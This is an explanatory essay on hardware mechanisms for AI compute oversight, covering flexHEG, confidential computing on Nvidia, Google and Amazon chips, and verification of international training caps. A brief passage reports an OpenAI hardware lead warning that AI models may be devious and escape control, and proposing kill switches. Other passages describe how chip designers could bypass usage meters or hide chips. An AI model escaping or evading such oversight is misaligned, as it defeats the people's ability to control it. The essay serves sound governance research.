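The most ambitious design, called flexHEG, puts these functions under programmable rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor, now usually called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

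Suppose the responsible parties agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations unless the model passes a safety test. FlexHEG chips could enforce the rule as follows:

1. The parties write the rule as a firmware update. The guarantee processors accept it only if enough of the authorized parties have signed it, such as three out of five.
2. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator and shares the count with the others over encrypted links.
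3. When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processors block further work until they receive proof of the test.
4. If somebody opens an enclosure, sensors erase the secret keys and blow tiny fuses that disable the accelerator permanently.

The developer could keep its model and data private, but it would have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, to keep the chips running. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size, to keep the parties from using updates to impose ever harsher ones.

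Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare ways to add oversight functions to AI hardware. Building them into the accelerator gives the best security but needs the chip designer's help. They estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip designers started in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing machines or changing only the firmware would be faster, but the oversight functions would be easier to defeat.

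Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks out of reach, judging by Ansari's ratings from April 2026:

| Function | What the hardware needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed meter | Protected counter and secret key | Needs research and development |
| Offline license | Meter, permanent public key and a way to slow the chip | Needs research and development |
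| Limit on links | Chip identities and control of the links | Speculative inside the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
| FlexHEG | Guarantee processor and sealed enclosure | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Needs research and development" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and colleagues were building a demonstration of flexHEG from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

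### What shipped chips can prove

Chips already in data centers contain some of the necessary parts, because cloud customers want to protect their data. The main technique is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation lets the customer confirm that the protection is working before sending any data.

Nvidia has gone furthest in building confidential computing into the accelerator. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that the feature first shipped on the H100 in July 2023, about four years after Nvidia began researching it at one customer's request. Nvidia stores a secret key in each GPU during manufacture. The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and a customer can check a signed report of the GPU's state. The H100's protection does not extend to large-scale training,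 which uses many GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

Google's own security chip, Titan, gives a machine an identity and checks its software at startup. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that uses Titan and a "hardened" TPU platform to answer requests from people's phones. Google says the platform's protections are comparable to those of confidential computing. Yet elsiejang1 writes that a Google representative had confirmed a month earlier that TPUs did not support confidential computing on the chip. Both statements may be right, because Google protects the data by running only approved software and removing administrators' access, whereas Nvidia gives the customer evidence from the accelerator itself.

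Google checks the state of a TPU server in this service by comparing the server's report with Google's reference values. If they match, Google gives the server a secret key. The user's phone checks the server that receives its request but relies on Google's internal system to check the TPUs behind it. Google publishes digital fingerprints of the software and has said it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

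Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, a set of chips and software that isolates customers from each other and from Amazon's staff. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says customers can prove to any party that only trusted software is running on their rented server. In the 2025 talk *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, William Yap and a colleague introduced a version for servers with GPUs and AI accelerators. The proof covers the server that controls the Trainium chips but provides little evidence about the chips' own work. Amazon planned an encrypted path for data all the way to Trainium2, according to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024). However, elsiejang1 found no sign in public documents that Trainium encrypts its memory.

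| System | What it can attest | Who can check | Who controls the keys behind the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia confidential computing | A genuine GPU in a protected state with approved firmware | The customer, or anyone the customer gives the report to | Nvidia |
| Google's Titan and hardened TPU platform | Approved software on a TPU server | Google; outside inspection planned | Google |
| Amazon's Nitro with Trainium | Approved software on the server that controls the chips | The customer, or anyone the customer gives the report to | Amazon |

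None of the three systems, as publicly described, signs a count of operations for a regulator. Nvidia comes closest to having the necessary parts in the accelerator. It also usually vouches for machines that other companies operate, while Google and Amazon vouch for machines they operate themselves.

### What developers have said and built

OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* in 2024, before it had its own chip. The paper called for accelerators that can prove they are genuine and for model weights that only authorized chips can decrypt. It also suggested research on remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data center or wipe its data after a break-in. OpenAI's concern was theft of its models, and the plan included outside auditors mainly to reassure AI developers about the companies that host their models.

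Google DeepMind had a similar concern that month. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest level of security.

In a September 2025 keynote, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware and a former leader of TPU development at Google, said safety "has to be built into the hardware". He argued that current safety work assumes people can always turn the system off, and called AI models "really devious". He proposed kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster, sensors in the chip to detect unusual computing or memory patterns, and protected areas that enforce rules on the model. The Next Platform covered the keynote in *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*.

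Ho was worried about a model that escapes its developer's control, which a kill switch could stop. His sensors could also help a regulator, since unusual patterns might reveal an undeclared training run, but he did not propose sending the readings to anyone outside the company. The developer would presumably control the kill switch too, so it could not stop OpenAI from breaking a rule.

Nine months later, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI described the chip's speed, efficiency and planned deployment but mentioned no kill switch, usage meter or other safety function. Ho also discussed performance and deployment in an August talk, according to the summary on OpenAI's forum (2026). The chip may have security features that OpenAI did not publicize. The company has advertised for an engineer to "co-architect secure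 silicon" with its chip teams and foundries (*Hardware Platform Security Architect*), so this chip or a later one seems likely to include some protection for OpenAI's own data and models.

Other custom chips have security features. Ironwood has a built-in root of trust, the component that later security checks depend on, and starts only approved firmware. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) discusses Microsoft's Cerberus security system alongside those of Nvidia and Google. But no custom chip announced so far appears to have a meter that reports to an outside body, a license that a regulator can withhold, or a limit on links that the chip's owner cannot change.

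### Why a custom chip could be easier to equip

Google could add an oversight function to the TPU without persuading a supplier, a server maker and hundreds of customers to cooperate. It controls the chip, firmware, network and data center, so its engineers could build a meter into the next generation of the chip and write the software to collect the readings. Google already made a comparable change when it extended its security hardware to TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, to support its private service for phones.

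A single company's network is also more uniform. O'Gara and colleagues warn that it is hard to enforce limits on links with management software, because data centers combine equipment from different suppliers in different layouts. Google knows exactly how it connects its TPUs, and it controls the optical switches that carry all traffic between racks in a superpod. It could test a limit in those switches before changing the chip.

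Custom chips are also easier to protect physically. Outsiders have little chance to open a TPU in a guarded Google building, whereas a company that designs chips for sale has to assume that some buyers will take them apart. A sealed enclosure would also cause fewer problems if the company that designed it did the repairs.

Oversight functions threaten sales of custom chips less than sales of GPUs. Nvidia fears that controls in its GPUs would drive foreign customers to Huawei, but Google wouldn't lose sales by adding controls to TPUs it never planned to sell. This advantage is shrinking as Google places TPUs in other companies' data centers. Customers who rent TPUs could also object to a meter, though a count of clock cycles would reveal much less about their use than Google already knows.

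Google could therefore add the functions cheaply, but none of this gives it a reason to do so. Google and Nvidia built their existing protections because customers wanted privacy. No customer is asking for a chip that reports to a regulator, so the case for custom chips depends on a legal requirement or a credible threat of one.

### When the inspected company designs the device

Most research on these mechanisms assumes that the owner will attack a device made by someone else. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who won't spend much on an attack, owners who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, and owners who don't care if they are caught. An American cloud company probably belongs in one of the first two groups. But if it designed the chip, it could include a way to bypass the meter, so it would not need to attack the device and could leave no trace of tampering.

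Ansari makes a related point about governments. Opening and editing thousands of chips one at a time is too slow to be worthwhile, so the more serious danger is that someone inserts a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which then spreads through an entire production run. An outside attacker would have to infiltrate the company to do this, whereas the designer's own engineers already have the access they need.

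Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its private TPU service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the firm's consultants Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against malicious insiders. They concluded that user data was safe from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. They considered this exception unavoidable, since whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. This is reassuring for a phone user worried about a rogue employee, but a regulator has to guard against the remaining case, in which the company as a whole decides to break a rule.

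No evidence suggests that Google or Amazon would cheat in this way, and both would risk a great deal if a whistleblower exposed them. The weakness still matters because the rule is meant to work even when a company has a strong motive to break it, such as when a rival is about to overtake it.

As with location checks, each custom chip design needs its own security review, and each new generation may need another. OpenAI took only nine months to get from Jalapeño's initial design to a version ready for manufacturing, which leaves little time for outsiders to examine a security function and ask for changes. Egan writes in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that hardware and cloud companies are developing protections for AI accelerators with limited input from the wider security community.

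A requirement to build in oversight functions that applied only to Nvidia would now miss more than a third of the world's AI compute, including every TPU. It would also give developers a reason to switch to chips without them. Inspectors would depend on Google or OpenAI for samples of chips that aren't for sale. Each company could choose which chips to hand over, and those might not match the ones in its data centers.

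### Possible remedies

Companies could share an open design for the most sensitive part. Google, AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have worked together on Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can read. Google (2024) says it uses Caliptra in its hardware security, and describes the company's protections for processors including TPUs. Like a shared component for location checks, a shared meter would greatly reduce the work of separate reviews but spread any flaw to every company using it. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the finished chip follows it, so an open design alone can't resolve the conflict of interest.

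Independent auditors could check whether it does. NCC Group's review of Google's service took ten consultants a total of 100 working days. Yearly reviews of that size at five companies would take 500 days, or the work of between two and three full-time staff. This would cost very little compared with designing the chips, but an audit of a usage meter would have to be more thorough. NCC Group worked remotely from documents and code that Google supplied, which can reveal software flaws but cannot confirm what is in the chips. A stronger audit would select chips at random from working data centers and take some of them apart. Google also paid for NCC Group's review and agreed its scope, whereas the auditor of a usage meter should answer to the regulator.

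A separate module from another maker deals with the conflict more directly. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a commercial precedent. Apple runs some of its AI services in Google's data centers, and for components that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. It also keeps a permanent record of the hardware and publishes the software for inspection. A single dishonest supplier would therefore find it hard to deceive Apple. The service uses Nvidia GPUs with Google's Titan chip, so it hasn't shown that the same approach works on TPUs.

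Petrie and Aarne suggest putting an independent guarantee processor in the network card, which another company could make with less help from the accelerator's designer. This suits Nvidia's machines better than Google's. Nvidia's large clusters send much of their traffic through network cards, but the 9,216 TPUs in a Google superpod communicate through links built into the chips. Training data and finished weights would pass through a module in the network card, but most of the communication during training would not. A single superpod could cross California's threshold without that communication reaching the card. Amazon's network cards are part of Nitro, its own security hardware, so an outside module would have to replace Nitro or work around it.

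A check at the foundry could cover almost every designer. A regulator could approve one security block and require TSMC to insert it into the layout of every large accelerator. Foundries already do something similar for suppliers who don't want chip designers to see their circuits. TSMC or a packager could then install the secret keys under the regulator's supervision, so the designer would never hold them. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs as well as most custom chips, the requirement would not favor either kind.

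TSMC could confirm that the block was present and unaltered, but the designer would still control the circuits around it. For example, the designer could connect the meter to one clock and run the arithmetic units on a faster one. Auditors would have to check those connections for each chip, though this would be much less work than reviewing a whole security system. TSMC would also need legal authority to examine layouts that its contracts may prevent it from analyzing. The requirement would not apply to SMIC.

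For American companies under domestic regulation, an open block that the foundry installs and auditors check seems the most promising of these options. It removes the meter and its keys from the designer's control without requiring a sealed enclosure around every chip. Only future generations of chips could include it, so a regulator that wanted results sooner would have to start by auditing the security chips and software that Google and Amazon already use.

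## Verifying an agreement to limit AI when developers design their own chips

If states agreed to cap training runs or pause some AI work, each would need evidence that its rivals were complying. American and Chinese regulators, however, have no power to demand records from each other's developers.

No agreement to limit AI exists, but governments and developers moved a little closer to one in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also began a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree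 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but none of these steps limits training.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the checks in eight proposals by the problem they address: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

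Proposed caps on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 35% utilization, one Ironwood superpod could perform 10^24 8-bit operations in about 19 hours, but would need more than two years for 10^27. Inspectors would therefore have to watch parts of a superpod to enforce the lowest cap, but could concentrate on much larger groups of chips to enforce the highest.

### Declaring every large stock of chips

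*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organizations declare the large stocks of AI chips they own and the work those chips do. Inspectors then check that the declarations are accurate and complete. The scheme covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months and exempts smaller users.

Custom chips leave fewer owners to list, since Google can declare millions of TPUs from one inventory. But the record of what the chips are used for is no shorter, because Google uses its TPUs for search, advertising, cloud customers and its own models.

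Many chips would already be in use when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million figure rests partly on Epoch AI's assumption that Google owned every TPU.

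Inspectors also have to look beyond declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, but an earlier system focused on declared facilities missed serious violations. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, if nobody was trying to hide them, but could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state was trying to hide it. It takes only about 4,300 Ironwood chips, or 67 racks, to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s.

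### Comparing declarations with foundry output

An inspector can test a declaration against the number of chips that the foundry should have produced:

working dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield

Here is an invented example. A developer has its own accelerator, which has one large die and is as fast as Ironwood. The foundry started 20,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 1.2 million dies. The developer reports a yield of 60% and declares 720,000 chips, so the numbers agree. But suppose the true yield was higher:

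| True yield | Working chips | Undeclared chips | Days for the undeclared chips to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 720,000 | 0 | – |
| 61% | 732,000 | 12,000 | 60 |
| 65% | 780,000 | 60,000 | 12 |
| 70% | 840,000 | 120,000 | 6 |

The last column assumes 8-bit operations and 35% utilization. An error of one percentage point would hide more chips than a full Ironwood superpod contains.

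Yield is hard to estimate from outside. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a standard model that allows for defects clustering on the wafer:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A is the die's area, D is the average number of defects per unit of area, and a lower α means more clustering. For a die of 8 square centimeters with an α of 3, 0.07 defects per square centimeter gives a yield of 60%, and 0.06 gives 64%. A difference of one defect per 100 square centimeters therefore changes the hypothetical developer's output by about 50,000 chips. Random variation mostly evens out over 20,000 wafers, so the inspector's main difficulty is that only the companies involved know the average defect rate.

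The definition of a working die also matters, because a die with a few defects can still be usable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells the main version with 132 active, which lets it use dies with a few defects. Nvidia has a reason to sell every die it can, and its sales leave invoices, but a developer that keeps its chips could record slightly defective dies as scrap and secretly use them.

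To narrow the uncertainty, inspectors could watch the foundry test dies and destroy the rejects. At TSMC, they could also compare the chip's defect rate with that of other customers' chips made by the same process. Memory would provide another check. If the invented chip used eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 60,000 hidden chips would need 480,000 stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of this memory. To hide the chips, the developer would need false records from a memory company as well as a false yield.

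The comparison would be less precise for China's domestic chips. The yield for Huawei's larger dies at SMIC is roughly estimated at 26%, so an error of five percentage points would amount to nearly a fifth of output. SMIC also has fewer large customers whose defect rates an inspector could compare.

### Inspecting sites and monitoring traffic

Uppsala University (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of computing power, with on-site inspections as a backup. In its study of arms control, international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

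An inspector at a TPU site could count the 144 racks of a superpod in one visit and open a random sample. Identifying the chips inside would be harder than identifying GPUs, because the inspector might have no independently bought chip for comparison. The foundry could help by giving each die a mark that is hard to copy.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. Uppsala University points out that GPUs, unlike the nerve agent sarin, have civilian uses such as training medical models. Baker and colleagues therefore propose network taps, which would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors could check whether it fits the declared work.

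Taps between servers are easier to build than taps between chips, which would require changing the hardware next to the chips. In a TPU superpod, the optical links between racks look like a practical place for a tap, but a tap there would miss traffic within each rack. Google would also have to explain its data format and share the keys to any encrypted traffic. Inspectors of Nvidia systems could learn more from public documentation and customers.

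Power meters could detect undeclared work by showing that chips used more electricity than the declared work required. Inspectors wouldn't need access to the data, but they would have to know how much power each kind of work takes on that chip. The method is also imprecise, which matters more when one company owns a lot of computing power. For Google's TPUs, a 1% error would leave about 40,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about six weeks. The same error at a company with 10,000 GPUs would leave only 100 GPUs unaccounted for.

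### Rerunning samples of declared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check training without watching all of it. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep records showing how training had produced them. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply, so that nobody could train on untracked chips.

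Later proposals develop this into the following procedure:

1. The developer stores versions of the model from different points in training, along with the code and data.
2. It gives inspectors digital fingerprints of these records, so it can't change the records later without detection.
3. The inspectors choose short stretches of training at random.
4. They rerun each stretch on machines they trust and compare the result with the next stored version.

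They can do the same with a finished model by rerunning some of its answers. The chance of catching at least one false record is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of samples)

If 1% of records are false, 299 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples. These numbers barely depend on how many records there are, so checking a very large developer needn't take many more reruns than checking a small one.

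This sampling can expose a false record but not work that the developer left out of its records. Shavit's snapshots help find such work, because the weights of a secret model have to be in some chips' memory. If a secret run occupied 10% of the chips, snapshots from 29 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. A developer might also fabricate training records for work it never did, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch that.

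Inspectors also need suitable machines to rerun the work. They can buy H100s from many sellers, but they would need Google's help to rerun TPU work on TPUs. Baker and colleagues warn that the inspected side's chips could contain backdoors. They suggest having the developer convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware, or emulating the chip in software.

In an interview, one expert estimated that emulation takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. If inspectors wanted to rerun a millionth of a training run that used 10,000 TPUs for 90 days, the sample would cover 21.6 chip-hours. Emulating it would take 216,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 100 comparable chips for 90 days. A government could afford that, but it would be slow, and somebody would first have to build an accurate emulator.

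### When an honest rerun doesn't match

Two chips can run the same program correctly and get slightly different answers, because they round numbers after each step and add them in different orders. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

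*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an operation that produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. In the tests for *EigenAI* (2026), every output matched when two H100 machines ran the same software, but none matched exactly between an A100 and an H100. Since two of Nvidia's own chips can produce results this different, a mismatch between a TPU and a GPU is weak evidence that Google cheated.

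One solution is to reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya built software that predicts every bit of a language model's calculations on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, using only ordinary processors. The inspector needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya's method takes much less computation than emulating a whole chip because it copies only the arithmetic. He estimates that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 samples a day. Exact matching also makes the rounding errors evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer.

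So far this approach works only for Nvidia chips running trained models. Cankaya expects it to transfer to other hardware, and researchers have studied AMD's chips in a similar way. They could probably study a TPU by renting one, but they could study OpenAI's Jalapeño or Meta's MTIA only if those companies gave them access. Training is also harder to reproduce, because some common training software adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

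Another solution is to require all chips to add numbers in the same order. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes RepOps, a software library that enforces a single order across different hardware. But the order within a GPU's matrix units is built into the chip, so a common order might prevent developers from using some of their chips' fastest circuits.

Inspectors could instead accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that such statistical checks will remain necessary where companies use several kinds of chip and their own software. But a cheater can hide small changes within the permitted error. For a custom chip, inspectors might have to set the permitted error by testing hardware the developer supplied, and the developer would benefit from making the chip seem more erratic than it is.

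### Rivals who distrust each other's chips

A meter built into the chip could make many of these checks easier, but neither the United States nor China would readily trust one in the other's chips. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and American inspectors would have just as much reason to doubt a meter in Huawei's Ascend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

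Custom chips make this distrust harder to overcome. Experts in both countries can take apart Nvidia GPUs, and Western laboratories have opened Huawei's processors, but Chinese researchers can't easily buy Google's TPUs. An agreement would also need an exception to US export controls so that Google could send its Ironwood TPUs to Chinese inspectors.

Most proposed answers avoid relying on the rival's chip:

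| Proposed answer | How it would build trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and other outside sensors | Both sides agree on a simple design, scan the devices and take some apart | Developers are testing parts; no complete method exists |
| Network taps | The same, with strict limits on what the devices can transmit | Early pilots; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Trusted cluster for reruns | Inspectors supply and secure the machines; the host controls what information leaves | Nobody has built one for an agreement between rivals |
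| Joint checks during manufacturing | Neutral experts compare finished chips with the approved design | Research stage |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Inspectors talk to staff without relying on any chip | Could begin soon; reliability uncertain |

In a trusted cluster, the host could protect its model by letting only a pass or fail result leave the building. This is less convincing if inspectors must do the reruns on the host's own TPUs. Checks during manufacturing might help, but *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

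Pilots have begun only on Nvidia hardware. The engineering company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is combining network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing operates H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to attack, and the team will publish its failures as well as its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, but the public attack tests should provide useful evidence. Similar tests on TPUs would need Google's cooperation.

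Interviews depend less on the type of chip than other checks do. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and a large project would be hard to hide from all of them. But a state could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group, and a company that designs and operates its own chips would need fewer outside accomplices.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a stricter fallback, which requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't confirm that the chips are being used within the rules. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. This would give Google a strong reason to help inspectors, because if they had an approved method for Nvidia GPUs but none for TPUs, Google would have to shut down its TPUs while competitors kept their GPUs running.

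### The closing window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. Chip production and the chips themselves are still concentrated, but over time more chips could spread to places where nobody tracks them, and developers could learn to train across many small sites. More efficient algorithms could also let smaller clusters train dangerous models. If a developer created a dangerous model, other states could not confirm that it had deleted every copy.

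Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If dangerous training now required 100,000 H100s, it would require only 10,000 after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. Hidden sites become hard to find at that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise warned that the opportunity for such oversight could end within a few years.

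Custom chips don't clearly speed this up, because most of their designers still depend on TSMC. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power instead. Google and Amazon have mostly rented out their chips, although Google has recently started selling hardware.

Koopmanschap and Barten partly answer the closing-window argument. They expect chip manufacturing to remain concentrated in the coming years and consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Tracking new chips could therefore keep working even as old, hidden ones become harder to find. But China is already expanding production at SMIC, so an agreement would need inspectors in both Taiwan and mainland China. The number of factories would still be small, though getting access to them would be politically difficult.

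Another reply is that hidden chips will matter less as new ones greatly outnumber them. Barnett answers that a hidden stock large enough for a dangerous run is a problem however small its share of the world total. Better algorithms would also make those old chips more useful.

A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't tell governments when to act. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return, so someone could give the same warning every year. The technical checks are also immature, so states that signed an agreement now might have to rely on counts, inspections and shutdowns. It is also unclear whether they would accept inspectors at sensitive sites, although Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

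These objections weigh more against an immediate cap than against keeping better records. Barnett also recommends more modest steps that would not stop AI development, such as tracking chips and studying ways to monitor them. For custom chips, keeping the foundry's yield and scrap records seems especially urgent, because inspectors can't recount discarded dies years later as they can the chips in a data center.
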